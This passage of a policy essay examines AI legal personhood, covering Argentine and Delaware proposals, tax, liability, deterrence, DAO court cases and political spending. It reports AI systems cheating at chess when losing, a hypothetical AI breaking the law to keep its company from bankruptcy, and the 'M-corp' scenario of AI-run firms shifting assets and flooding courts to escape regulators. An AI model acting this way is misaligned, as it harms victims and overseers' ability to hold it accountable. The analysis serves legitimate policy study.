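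The promoter has the strongest financial reason to keep the company out of trouble, but that reason may not last. If the promoter's liability covers only what the company owes when it starts, a hospital injured ten years later could not claim against the promoter. The legal representative could still refuse to sign, but the power this gives depends on who can appoint a replacement. If the AI system can, the representative is in much the same position as Victor, the nominee, except that the representative does not hold the money and so cannot steal it as easily.

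The company would also have to comply with beneficial ownership rules written for humans. Argentina already requires companies to report their beneficial owners, and a 2024 law created a national register of them. When nobody owns or controls enough of a company to qualify, the rules treat the human who directs, manages or represents it as the beneficial owner. An automated company without shareholders would presumably report its legal representative, much as Victor could truthfully give his own name.

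The government sent the bill to Congress in May 2026 as part of a replacement for the companies law of 1972, and it had not become law by late September. If Congress passes it in this form, Argentine courts will be able to seize an automated company's assets, as Milei promises. But the company's AI manager will also have a fund with no owner who can take it back, which Delaware's draft is designed to prevent.

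### Tax on $1 million of profit

The cost of tax is easier to estimate than the cost of lawsuits. Under American federal income tax, the amount owed on a profit depends heavily on who owns it. The figures here leave out state income taxes, self-employment tax and special deductions.

If an owner uses an AI system as a tool, its profit is her income. At the top federal rate of 37%, she owes $370,000 on $1 million of profit. Putting the business in a one-member LLC usually doesn't change this. Under the Treasury's classification rules, the tax authority disregards such a company unless it chooses to be taxed as a corporation, so the member reports the profit as her own. An AIC would probably get the same federal treatment. Delaware's draft would also tax the member on the profit and charge the company $1,000 a year.

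The Treasury's default rules cover companies with one or more owners, but not companies with none. A founder could avoid the uncertainty by choosing corporate tax before leaving. The company would then pay 21%, or $210,000. Shareholders in an ordinary corporation also pay tax on their dividends, but an ownerless company has nobody to pay dividends to. Congress also penalises corporations that retain profits to spare their shareholders tax, but that penalty would be hard to apply to a company without shareholders.

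| How the $1 million is earned | Who owes the tax? | Federal income tax | Who has the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an owner's AI tool | The owner | $370,000 | The owner |
| Through a one-member company | The member | $370,000 | The company, until the member takes it |
| Through an ownerless company that pays tax as a corporation | The company | $210,000 | The company |
| Through an undeclared wallet | A human or firm behind it, if there is one; otherwise unclear | Nothing, unless the authorities find it | Whoever holds the key |

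An AI person would probably pay $210,000 if Congress taxed it like a corporation. The ownerless company pays the same amount, the undeclared wallet pays nothing, and the owner pays $370,000 on her tool's earnings. Personhood would therefore add tax mainly for AI systems that currently pay none. AI tools earn much more money for well-off owners, and personhood could reduce the tax on that money and transfer what remained to the AI system. Congress could prevent the reduction by setting a higher rate for AI persons.

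Tax would considerably slow an AI person's accumulation of capital, though less than it slows a rich human's. In the earlier example, $1 million earning 5% a year grew to $11.5 million in 50 years. If the return is interest and the investor pays 21% tax on it each year, the fund grows to only about $6.9 million. At 37%, it grows to about $4.7 million. A purpose trust would do worse than a company, because a trust that keeps its income starts paying the 37% rate at about $16,000 of income a year.

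Running costs widen the tax gap between humans and AI systems. A human translator who earns $100,000 and spends $60,000 on rent and food generally cannot deduct those costs. A company that earns the same amount and spends $60,000 on computing pays $8,400 in tax on the remaining $40,000. The cost of running an AI system would count as a business expense unless a legislature decided otherwise.

The wallet's tax bill also may not stay at zero. American crypto exchanges have had to report their customers' sales since 2025, so an AI system that needs dollars may have to sell through an exchange that has a human's name on file, or pay a nominee to do it. If a human owns the wallet, that human already owes tax on the profit, and personhood for the AI system would not help the tax authority find the wallet.

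### Why trade unions refused incorporation

Organisations with money have turned down legal personhood before because they feared the liability it would bring. In 1871 the British Parliament let trade unions register and hold property through trustees without becoming corporations. Union leaders believed this kept their funds safe from lawsuits. In 1900, workers on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales went on strike, and the company sued their union. The House of Lords ruled in 1901 that a registered union could be sued in its own name, and the union had to pay £23,000 in damages plus legal costs.

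American unions faced the same choice. In December 1902, Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, debated Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, in Boston. Brandeis urged unions to incorporate. He argued that they were already liable in theory but immune in practice, because suing them was awkward and their funds were hard to reach. He thought this immunity made them reckless and lost them public sympathy. Gompers expected hostile judges to use incorporation to drain union funds. Most unions agreed and stayed unincorporated.

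Brandeis's case for incorporating unions is much like Milei's case for AI companies. Gompers's refusal is evidence for premise 3, because unions would hardly have resisted a status they thought harmless. It is also evidence against premise 4, since the organisations that had the most to lose from the duties declined them.

Taff Vale shows, however, that staying unincorporated did not always protect a union from lawsuits. The judges allowed the suit because the union had a registered name, officers and a fund held by trustees. The US Supreme Court similarly held in 1922 that the unincorporated United Mine Workers could be sued. A court might likewise find a way to reach the money of an AI system with a well-known business and a bank account in a nominee's name. It would have more trouble reaching money controlled by a private key, because there would be no trustee it could order to pay.

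Staying unincorporated could also expose individual members to lawsuits. When a hatters' union organised a boycott of a firm in Danbury, Connecticut, the firm sued the members themselves and obtained orders against the homes and savings of more than 200 of them. The humans who run or profit from an AI system might face similar claims, and limited liability would give them a reason to register it. The system would have no such reason, because it has no personal assets to protect.

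After the judges in Taff Vale exposed British unions' funds to lawsuits, many unions joined the organisation that became the Labour Party, and its affiliated membership more than doubled between 1901 and 1903. By 1906, five years after the ruling, the unions had enough political influence to get Parliament to pass the Trade Disputes Act, which protected their funds from most such suits. AI systems have no voters behind them, whereas the unions had millions of potential ones, but a rich AI-run company could try to use money to change its duties.

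### Who would register

An AI system with an undeclared wallet would have to decide whether registration was worth the tax. It keeps all its profit while unregistered but only 79 cents of each dollar as a legal person taxed at 21%, so it gains from registering only if its pre-tax profit rises by more than about 27%. Profit might rise by far more than that, leaving the system richer even after tax, because a legal person can open a bank account, enforce its contracts and serve clients who will not pay an anonymous wallet.

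Voluntary registration therefore tends to attract the AI systems whose growth it speeds up, and to miss those it would slow down. The public could still benefit, because registered systems would pay tax and their victims would know whom to sue, but this is different from slowing the systems' growth, which is the benefit described in the brake claim. An AI system could also register by mistake, or because its goals included obeying the law, but neither possibility is a safe basis for predicting what the most ambitious systems would do.

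The threat of enforcement changes this calculation. If a system expected to lose a third of its unregistered profit to frozen tokens and seizures, it would do better to register and pay 21% tax, even if its business didn't grow. But the slowdown would come from the freezing and seizing, and a state can do both without making AI systems legal persons. Registration would give these systems a safer alternative, which might be useful if the state wanted hidden ones to come forward.

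Delaware's AIC has a similar problem attracting human owners. An owner can already have an AI system run an ordinary LLC and keep limited liability, without meeting a minimum capital requirement, logging every act, or accepting that the company is treated as knowing everything in its model's training data. The annual tax on a Delaware LLC has long been $300, compared with $1,000 for an AIC. The AIC offers possible exemptions from Delaware's rules and clearer protection against the argument that the AI system was the owner's agent. That might appeal to a large firm worried about untested liability, but a small business would probably choose the LLC.

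Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that without a lawful home in the United States, autonomous businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Some cautious firms may well stay if Delaware offers them clear rules. But anyone who would go offshore to avoid capital requirements and lawsuits would still have that reason to leave after Delaware passed its bill.

Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee, made a related argument at a meeting in June. According to Spotlight Delaware, he said that AI agents are already making transactions and that no clear party is accountable when they go wrong. His example was Morgan Stanley, which was granting AI agents access to stock-trading platforms. But the bank is a legal person with far more money than an AIC would ever have to hold. It may be unclear whether the bank, its client or the software's developer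 should pay for a bad trade, but a court can settle that without adding an AIC to the parties who might have to pay.

A legislature could make registration compulsory and forbid banks and landlords from dealing with unregistered AI systems. That would help with premise 4, because a system that needed an office or a bank account would have to take on the duties. It would still leave out systems that needed neither.

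### Competition for charters

Governments may later loosen even the duties that AI-run companies accept at first, because governments earn money from the companies they charter. Spotlight Delaware reports that the state has more than two million companies, whose taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April 2026, when the billionaire Mark Cuban called for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency tied to the dollar, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's plan.

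Argentina is competing for the same businesses. The Next Web reports that officials there present the reform as a package that combines no AI regulation, a new category of non-human company and a low corporate tax rate. If Delaware required $100,000 in cash and Argentina required nothing, a founder could charter the company in Argentina and still sell translations to clients in Delaware.

American states have competed in this way for more than a century. New Jersey attracted many of the country's largest companies in the 1890s with permissive laws. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened those laws in 1913, Delaware, which had copied the looser version, took over much of the business. In March 2025, Delaware changed its law to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling owners, after Elon Musk had moved Tesla's charter to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware.

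Legal scholars disagree about whether this competition is harmful. William Cary, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, called it a race for the bottom in 1974, saying states pleased managers at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter, later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose home state let managers cheat them, so managers had a reason to choose good laws. His argument is reasonable for shareholders, who can read a company's charter before they invest. But it does not apply to a patient who takes the wrong dose because of Harbor Translations' mistake, and it has little force for an ownerless company, which has no share price.

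Competition between jurisdictions for charters mainly threatens the duties that come with a charter, such as minimum capital and the signed record of each act. Duties that depend on where a company does business are harder to avoid. A company that runs a shop in San Francisco must follow California's employment and sales tax laws wherever it is chartered. Congress could also set national minimum standards for AI-run companies. States could not undercut those standards, but Argentina still could.

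Delaware intends its strict rules as a starting point. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that if the trial goes well, she wants to move the AIC into the state's ordinary law. The legislature would then have to decide which of the trial's restrictions to keep, while other places might be imposing fewer. Under the draft, the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital and could lower it without a new law.

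## Whether penalties deter an AI-run company

The duties that come with a company charter restrain an AI-run company only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking them. Suppose Harbor Translations could make $1 million by selling its clients' confidential documents to their competitors. The authorities have a 30% chance of finding out, and the fine is $5 million. The expected fine is $1.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would not sell the documents.

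This assumes that the company can pay. If it holds only $200,000, the state can collect at most $200,000, and the expected loss falls to $60,000. On average the company comes out $940,000 ahead by breaking the law. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court could order. Raising the fine from $5 million to $50 million would change nothing, because the company can't pay either amount.

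The penalty deters only if 30% of what the state can collect is more than $1 million, so the company must have more than about $3.3 million ($1 million divided by 0.3) that the state can collect.

| Company's assets | Expected loss from the fine | Expected gain from breaking the law |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $60,000 | $940,000 |
| $1 million | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| $3.3 million | $1 million | About zero |
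| $5 million or more | $1.5 million | A loss of $500,000 |

The figures assume that the $1 million has left the company by the time the authorities act. If it is still there, the state can take it too, and $2.3 million of other assets would be enough. A lower chance of detection raises the amount needed. At 10%, the company would need $10 million, and the fine would have to be at least as large.

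A company can also have more to lose than its cash. If Harbor Translations has $200,000 in the bank and a business that would sell for another $5 million, a 30% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $1.56 million, and the company will probably obey the law. But this threat works only if the AI system directing the company can't reopen the next week under another name and win back the same clients.

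### Splitting a business into small companies

Requiring each company to hold more capital, as Delaware's draft would, may not solve the problem. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank explains why in a paper on AI personhood, which he outlines in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats personhood as a grant of limited liability and asset partitioning, and works out when the holder would still take efficient care, meaning it would spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

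AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide one business among many of them. Suppose Harbor Translations has $10 million and serves 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $3 million because of a mistranslated dose. As a single company, it can pay such a claim in full. If its owner splits it into 100 companies, each with $100,000 and one hospital to serve, an injured hospital collects $100,000 and bears the other $2.9 million. The split leaves the owner's total investment at $10 million, and every company would meet a $100,000 minimum capital requirement.

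The split also weakens the owner's incentive to be careful. The single company expects to pay about $3 million a year in claims, so it would gain by spending up to $1.5 million a year to halve the risk. The 100 small companies together expect to pay $100,000 a year, so halving the risk is worth only $50,000 a year to their owner. Managing 100 companies would be a burden for a human-run firm, but an AI system could run them all. Delaware's proposed tax of $1,000 per company would total $100,000 a year.

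Requiring each company to be somewhat larger wouldn't help much. Zucca finds that even entities with only a few units keep most of the liability shield. In the example, a company with five hospitals would hold $500,000, so a hospital with a $3 million claim would still be $2.5 million short.

### One model failing everywhere at once

Splitting would matter less if the small companies could share their risks through insurance. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing $1 million of harm. If their mistakes are unrelated, the total would be near $10 million in most years, and a common fund of $20 million would almost always cover it.

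But many AI entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make all of them fail together. If there is a 1% chance each year of a defect that causes $1 billion of harm, and no harm otherwise, the average harm is still $10 million a year. In a year when the defect occurs, the $20 million fund would pay only 2% of the claims.

The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca says it currently bears only a small fraction of the harm that the model's defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a bank makes loans and sells the right to the repayments. The bank has less reason to check its borrowers once investors carry the risk, so rules require it to keep at least 5% of the risk. Victims of an AI defect are like investors who bear whatever losses remain after the first slice of capital has gone. Unlike a patient who takes the wrong dose, however, those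 investors agreed to the risk and can demand a better return for it.

A 5% share would give the developer little reason to fix the defect. If each of the 1,000 companies has $100,000, together they can pay $100 million of the $1 billion. Suppose tests costing $3 million a year would let the developer remove the defect. Bearing 5% of the unpaid $900 million would cost it $450,000 a year on average, so it would skip the tests. If it had to bear all $900 million, it would expect to lose $9 million a year and would run them. Zucca concludes that developers will take efficient care only if they bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using their models can't pay, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work they do.

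Using the capital rules for insurers would leave another gap. Those rules often require enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If a shared failure has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, it falls within the remaining 0.5%, so the rule requires no capital for it. A developer that then halved the risk would prevent an average of $2 million of harm a year, but the capital requirement would not fall.

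Zucca would therefore add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. These measures seem more promising than a larger minimum for each company. They also depend very little on the AI system's legal status, since owners and developers are already legal persons.

### Thousands of machine corporations

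In *The Rights Monster*, published on 2 December 2026, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, describe a group of companies that resists punishment on purpose. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, summarises the paper's central worry about companies as being that they have acquired many of the rights of persons over several hundred years, and an AI system that runs a company can use all the rights it has.

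Hoel and Aguirre call such companies machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic (2026) recounts their scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already charters organisations run through blockchain software, and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one, the group immediately challenges the regulator in court, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold those assets.

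Existing law in American states generally lets a creditor undo a transfer that a debtor made to keep assets from its creditors. Courts infer that purpose from circumstances such as a gift to an affiliated company just after a lawsuit began, which is what happens in the scenario. A second rule applies whatever the debtor's purpose. If an insolvent company gives away $5 million and gets nothing of similar value in return, its creditors can usually recover the money from the recipient.

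The second rule matters because proving purpose could be hard. Hoel and Aguirre point out that evidence of an M-corp's intentions might lie in millions or billions of machine-reasoning documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that humans can't easily read. The presumptions about knowledge and intent in Delaware's draft would address part of this problem, but they would not apply to a company from the Marshall Islands.

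These remedies are slow, however. The system can create a company and transfer money to it within hours, while a court may need months to order one transfer reversed. Freezing the money early would help, and English courts can do this, but the US Supreme Court held in 1999 that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment merely to protect a claim for damages. Regulators often have wider powers than private creditors, so a wronged client would probably have more trouble with M-corps than the government would.

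The flood of lawsuits seems easier to contain. A company in an American federal court must appear through a licensed lawyer, so thousands of M-corps would need human lawyers to sign their filings, and a judge can penalise lawyers who file baseless claims. M-corps could still afford to cause a lot of delay with well-founded filings.

### Companies that were small from the start

A group that splits into separate companies before doing anything wrong is harder to deal with, since it has made no suspicious transfer for a court to undo. New York's highest court considered a human-run example in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* in 1966. The taxi that ran over Walkovszky, a pedestrian, belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs and carried $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum.

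Walkovszky asked the court to pierce the corporate veil, which means making a shareholder pay a company's debts. The court held that carrying minimal insurance and splitting the fleet among several companies were not enough to make Carlton personally liable, though it allowed Walkovszky to amend his claim. The judges distinguished Carlton's personal liability from the liability of the whole group of taxi companies, which a court may hold responsible if they are fragments of one business.

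Courts therefore pierce the veil only as an exception, when someone uses a company for fraud or injustice, as Chesterman notes. He expects that giving AI systems a shield like the corporate one would make this problem worse. If an M-corp has no human owner, piercing upwards would recover nothing, because nobody behind the company has money to take. Group liability is more useful, because if a court treats 100 sister companies as one business, the injured hospital can claim against their combined $10 million.

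Zucca's proposal would make group liability the rule instead of the exception, but someone would have to decide when companies are under common control. Two translation firms that rent the same model from the same developer are ordinary competitors. But if the copies running them share a treasury and take turns bidding for contracts, the firms look much more like Carlton's taxi companies. Copies with identical goals might also coordinate without communicating, leaving little evidence of control to show a judge. Making the developer liable avoids this problem because no one has to decide which companies belong together.

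### Whether an AI system fears bankruptcy

The threat of prison can deter a human executive even when her company has too little money for a fine to deter her. Suppose Harbor Translations has $200,000 and a human manager who would keep the $1 million from the crime herself. The fine would cost the company only $60,000 on average. But if she also faces a 5% chance of a prison sentence that she would pay $20 million to avoid, that risk is equivalent to losing another $1 million, and the crime is no longer worth committing.

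In the version of his column in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari argues that AI-run companies would be reckless partly because AI systems, unlike human executives, don't fear decades in jail. He adds that an AI executive might do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would mean the end of its purpose.

Milei finds these points inconsistent. In his reply, which the Presidencia de la Nación published, he argues that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI system, the system has more at stake than an executive who risks prison, so it should stay strictly within the law. He thinks AI-run firms will probably be more risk averse than humans, but admits that nobody knows for sure.

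Milei and Harari could both be right about the same AI system at different times. Suppose the system cares most about keeping its company alive, and can make an illegal deal that brings in $1 million but has a 30% chance of ruining the company. If the company has $5 million and no debts, the system refuses, as Milei predicts. If the company has $200,000 and owes $1 million next week, refusing means certain bankruptcy, while accepting gives it a 70% chance of survival. The system then takes the deal, as Harari predicts, although its goal hasn't changed.

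Human-run firms also gamble when they are close to failure. Many insolvent American savings banks did in the 1980s, when federal insurance covered their deposits. A human manager of such a firm can still go to prison, so Harari's point about jail is strongest for companies that are nearly bankrupt.

Harari supports his argument with an experiment by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which some AI models repeatedly cheated at chess against a powerful program when they were almost certain to lose by playing honestly. Their position resembled that of the company that owes $1 million next week. The experiment is weaker evidence about a healthy company, or about how a model would respond to penalties, because the models were no worse off losing by cheating than losing fairly.

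Bankruptcy usually would not end the AI system, though Milei and Harari also both assume it would. When Andon Market's money runs out, the model that runs as Luna will keep working for its developer's other customers. Milei's prediction therefore holds only if the system values its particular company's survival or can't continue without it. The prime-number system from earlier would treat each company as a tool, so it would compare $60,000 with $1 million and break the law. If it had another copy in another company, losing all the first company's money would barely interrupt its search.

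A legislature could try to make bankruptcy more final for the AI running a company, for instance by barring a model from running another company after its first one breaks the law. But if thousands of companies used the same model, the ban would close law-abiding ones along with the offender. If the ban covered only the individual copy, another copy would take over. Revoking the developer's licence to supply companies would be more effective, but it would punish the developer rather than the AI system.

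*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues more optimistically that AI-run companies raise no off-switch problem, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. Dissolution would be a serious penalty for a company with a valuable licence or reputation. But it would leave the model running, and American states generally need a legal ground to dissolve a company. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, the state would be dissolving one M-corp out of thousands.

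### Tornado Cash

Three American court decisions about unregistered businesses that operate through software help in judging Milei's preference for a company over "no protection at all". None involved an AI system acting for itself.

In the first, the US Treasury tried to sanction software that nobody owned. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. A user deposits, say, 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether in a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If many people have deposited the same amount, an outsider can't easily match the withdrawal to the depositor.

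North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, so in August 2022 the Treasury barred Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett 2024). The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. It found that nobody could own the code running Tornado Cash's pools, because after the developers permanently gave up control of it in 2020, nobody could change it, remove it or stop others from using it.

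The ruling supports part of Milei's argument, that harmful activity can be beyond the law's reach when no legal person stands behind it. Even before the users won, the sanctions had not stopped the pools from working, and Willett noted that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. But making Tornado Cash a legal person would not have helped, because nobody could have shut down the pools even if a judge had ordered it.

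The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was a "person" under the 1977 sanctions statute, because its ruling on property settled the case. Willett suggested that Congress might update the statute. Congress could presumably cover ownerless code directly without granting it any rights.

The case also has limited relevance to an AI system with a crypto wallet. The court was discussing code that nobody could control, whereas whoever has a wallet's key can spend what is in it. An AI system capable of running a translation business also needs computers, which somebody can switch off. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* similarly argues that many organisations behind other blockchain projects keep some control of their software, so the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them.

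Governments could also pursue the people behind Tornado Cash. By the time of the ruling, Dutch authorities had arrested one of its developers on money-laundering charges, and American prosecutors had charged two others.

### Ooki DAO

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is run through blockchain software. Its members usually hold digital tokens and use them to vote on what the software should do. Humans make the main decisions in most DAOs, so these organisations are not autonomous in the way an AI system might be.

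Ooki DAO began as an ordinary company, bZeroX LLC. From 2019, the company ran a platform where anyone with a crypto wallet could bet on currency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control of the platform to a DAO, whose token holders could vote to change the code or suspend trading. The platform kept running as before and collecting fees. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, the founders believed that becoming a DAO would put the platform beyond the regulator's reach.

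In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the regulator sued the DAO itself, which never appeared in court. Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California held it liable anyway. The commodities statute applies to any "person" and defines the term to include associations. Orrick found that the DAO was an unincorporated association, so it counted as a person under the statute although it had never registered. He imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the DAO's website shut down.

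Fintech and Digital Assets' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) asked who would pay the penalty on the DAO's behalf and how the DAO would convert any crypto assets into dollars. Members of an unincorporated association generally lack limited liability, but the regulator had told Judge Orrick that it was not seeking judgment against individual members who were not before the court. Orrick thought that closing the website might be the only way to give his ban on further violations any effect.

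After the judgment, the CFTC (2023) noted that it had already found the founders liable in a separate order, both for controlling the original company and as members of the DAO. That order was a more direct threat than the judgment to anyone thinking of copying them.

The case counts against the brake claim in two ways. First, a court imposed a duty on an organisation that no legislature had made a legal person, so registration wasn't necessary for liability. Second, the founders allegedly gave up a company because it exposed them to regulation, and the brake claim depends on AI systems not making that choice. However, a registered company with a bank account would have been much easier to collect from, which supports the claim. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* cautions that a default judgment has limited force as precedent because the defendant did not argue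 its side.

### Lido DAO and the liability of partners

Lido DAO pools its users' ether, uses it to earn rewards for verifying transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, and keeps a share of the rewards. According to the complaint in a lawsuit against it, Lido had pooled more than $30 billion and had over 70 employees. Andrew Samuels, who brought the suit, bought about 132 of Lido's tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, claiming that it should have registered the tokens as securities, and also sued four investment firms that held them. These investors argued in court through their own lawyers.

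In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a company called Dolphin CL argued that Lido could not be sued because it was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected this argument because the complaint described an organisation that had hired 70 people, kept a treasury and made decisions by a vote of its members.

Chhabria held that Samuels had adequately alleged that Lido was a general partnership. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership", and each can be liable for the partnership's debts. Three of the four firms, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, therefore had to keep defending themselves. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth because Samuels alleged too little about its part in running Lido. This early ruling assumed that Samuels's allegations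 were true, so it did not establish that anyone owed him money.

For humans, avoiding registration can mean more liability, as the Danbury hatters found. Milei's contrast between a company and no protection is more accurate for AI systems that act for nobody. The Californian rule requires two or more persons, and an AI system is not a legal person, so a group of copies running a translation business together would not be a partnership, however closely they cooperated. If each copy were a legal person, a court could treat them as partners and let the hospital claim from all of them. AI personhood would help restrain AI systems in this way, though the hospital would still have to find their money. This advantage would also disappear if the copies formed a company, as humans do.

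### Blaming the AI system in California

California has taken a different approach, without changing the legal status of AI systems. Since 1 January 2026, a law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, connected it with cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

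The law removes one excuse without making developers pay for every mistake. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained when it considered the bill that Californians were already responsible for injuries they caused through lack of ordinary care. If the hospital sues the woman who used the translation system, she can't argue that the system chose the wrong dose by itself, but she can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the error or that the hospital's pharmacist should have noticed it.

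AB 316 could help even when an AI system acts for nobody, because somebody developed the system. A large developer has far more money than an AI-run company with $100,000 in capital. The hospital would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the error. That may be difficult if strangers modified the model after its release, although the law also covers people who modify a model.

AI personhood could weaken the protection that AB 316 gives victims. The law still lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". If the AI system became a legal person, its developer could blame it under this provision. The victim would reply that AB 316 forbids this defense, and a court would have to decide whether to allow it.

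In California, a defendant who shares the blame for an injury pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose an AI system is a legal person, and a jury awards a patient $1 million for pain and suffering, assigning 60% of the fault to the AI system and 40% to its developer. The developer owes $400,000 and the AI system owes $600,000. If the AI system has only $200,000, the patient is left $400,000 short. This would be a small-scale version of the liability shield that Brakel fears, in which a firm lets an AI entity take the risks and then fail. A statute creating AI persons could prevent this by making developers and owners pay whatever part of its share the AI system could not.

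## Political influence and rights against the state

Legislatures decide how much AI-run companies must pay for the harm they cause, so an AI system with money would have a reason to influence them. Suppose the translation system tries to get a law passed that lets American courts use machine translation at criminal trials. The table shows which ways of doing this require legal status. Independent spending means paying for election advertising without coordinating with a candidate.

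| Channel | Is AI personhood enough? | Is an AI-directed company enough? | Is no legal status enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting and holding office | No; election law would have to change too | No, except in a few local elections | No |
| Donating to candidates | Only if election law counts an AI person as an individual | Not in federal elections, if the company pays tax as a corporation | No |
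| Independent spending on elections | Probably | Probably | No |
| Lobbying | Yes | Yes | Partly; the system can write to officials but cannot openly hire a lobbyist |
| Going to court | Yes | Yes, over the company's own rights | No |
| Publishing | Yes | Yes | Yes, if somebody hosts it |
| Advising officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being a supplier or employer | Yes | Yes | No; a human or a company has to sign the contracts |

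### Votes, advice and dependence

Companies are legal persons but cannot vote for president, so personhood alone would not give an AI system a vote. A few local governments do let companies vote. Fenwick Island, a beach town in Delaware, has let companies and trusts that own property there vote in town elections. In 2018 a property manager in Newark, Delaware, voted 31 times in a local referendum, once for each company he controlled. Under rules like these, an AI system that split its property among 100 companies could direct 100 votes without any law on AI personhood.

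In September 2025, Albania came closer than most countries to giving an AI system public office when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running it, so a human still held the legal authority. But if officials always follow such a system's ranking of the bids for a road, its output determines who builds the road. Informal advice can also give a system influence. An official who asks the translation system whether machine translation is reliable enough for a murder trial lets it influence demand for its own services.

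Software can also write to officials in bulk, though this doesn't always change their decisions. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. His comments supported the existing rules, which the commission repealed.

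A supplier that a government can't replace may have more influence. If a court service has used Harbor Translations for ten years and dismissed its human interpreters, a threat from Harbor to end the contract would worry the court more than any number of letters. Whoever can stop the translations has that leverage, and that may be the system's owner rather than the system itself.

### What *Citizens United* rested on

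Critics of corporate personhood discuss campaign money most often. In 2008 Citizens United, a conservative non-profit corporation, wanted to offer a video-on-demand film attacking Hillary Clinton during the presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcasts about candidates shortly before an election. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the ban on independent spending. It upheld disclosure rules and left in place the ban on corporate donations to candidates.

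Nilsson (2026), in *Are Corporations People?*, traces the flood of corporate money into campaigns through a series of Supreme Court decisions that led to this one. A popular reading of the ruling goes like this:

1. Companies are legal persons.
2. Legal persons have a right to spend money on elections, as a form of free speech.
3. So companies have that right.

Legal personhood does not guarantee a right to spend money on American elections, so AI personhood would not automatically bring that right. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York, wanted to donate to American candidates and print leaflets supporting one. A federal court ruled in 2011 that Congress could forbid both, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Nobody doubted that Bluman, a human being living lawfully in the country, was a legal person.

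Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion in *Citizens United* relied on other grounds. He wrote that the government may not restrict political speech because of who is speaking, partly because voters have an interest in hearing it. He described corporations as associations of citizens, who keep their rights when they act together. He also held that independent spending does not corrupt politicians, because the politicians have not agreed to anything in return. Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that corporations are not members of society, cannot vote or run for office, and may be under foreign control.

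Kennedy's grounds lead to different results for different AI-directed companies. A company with 50 American shareholders and an AI manager is an association of citizens as well as a source of speech. Because a zero-member LLC is not an association of anyone, a court could protect its spending only by holding that the source of political speech doesn't matter at all, which the Bluman decision makes difficult.

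Congress would have a good argument for excluding AI systems from elections. The court in Bluman v. FEC reasoned that the government may keep foreign citizens out of its elections because they are outside the American political community, and AI systems are outside it too. Federal rules already forbid foreign nationals to take part in an American company's decisions about election spending, but the definition of a foreign national doesn't appear to cover software. Until Congress changes that, an AI system can probably make those decisions.

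Legal personhood might let AI systems donate to political candidates, which they could not do through a company. The Federal Election Commission treats a donation from an LLC taxed as a corporation as a corporate donation, which is illegal, so the ownerless company in the earlier tax example could not give to a candidate. An individual can give a candidate $3,500 per election. If courts counted AI persons as individuals, 1,000 copies of the translation system could together give one candidate $3.5 million per election. Congress could prevent this by defining "individual" as a human being.

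### Whether corporate power comes from personhood or from wealth

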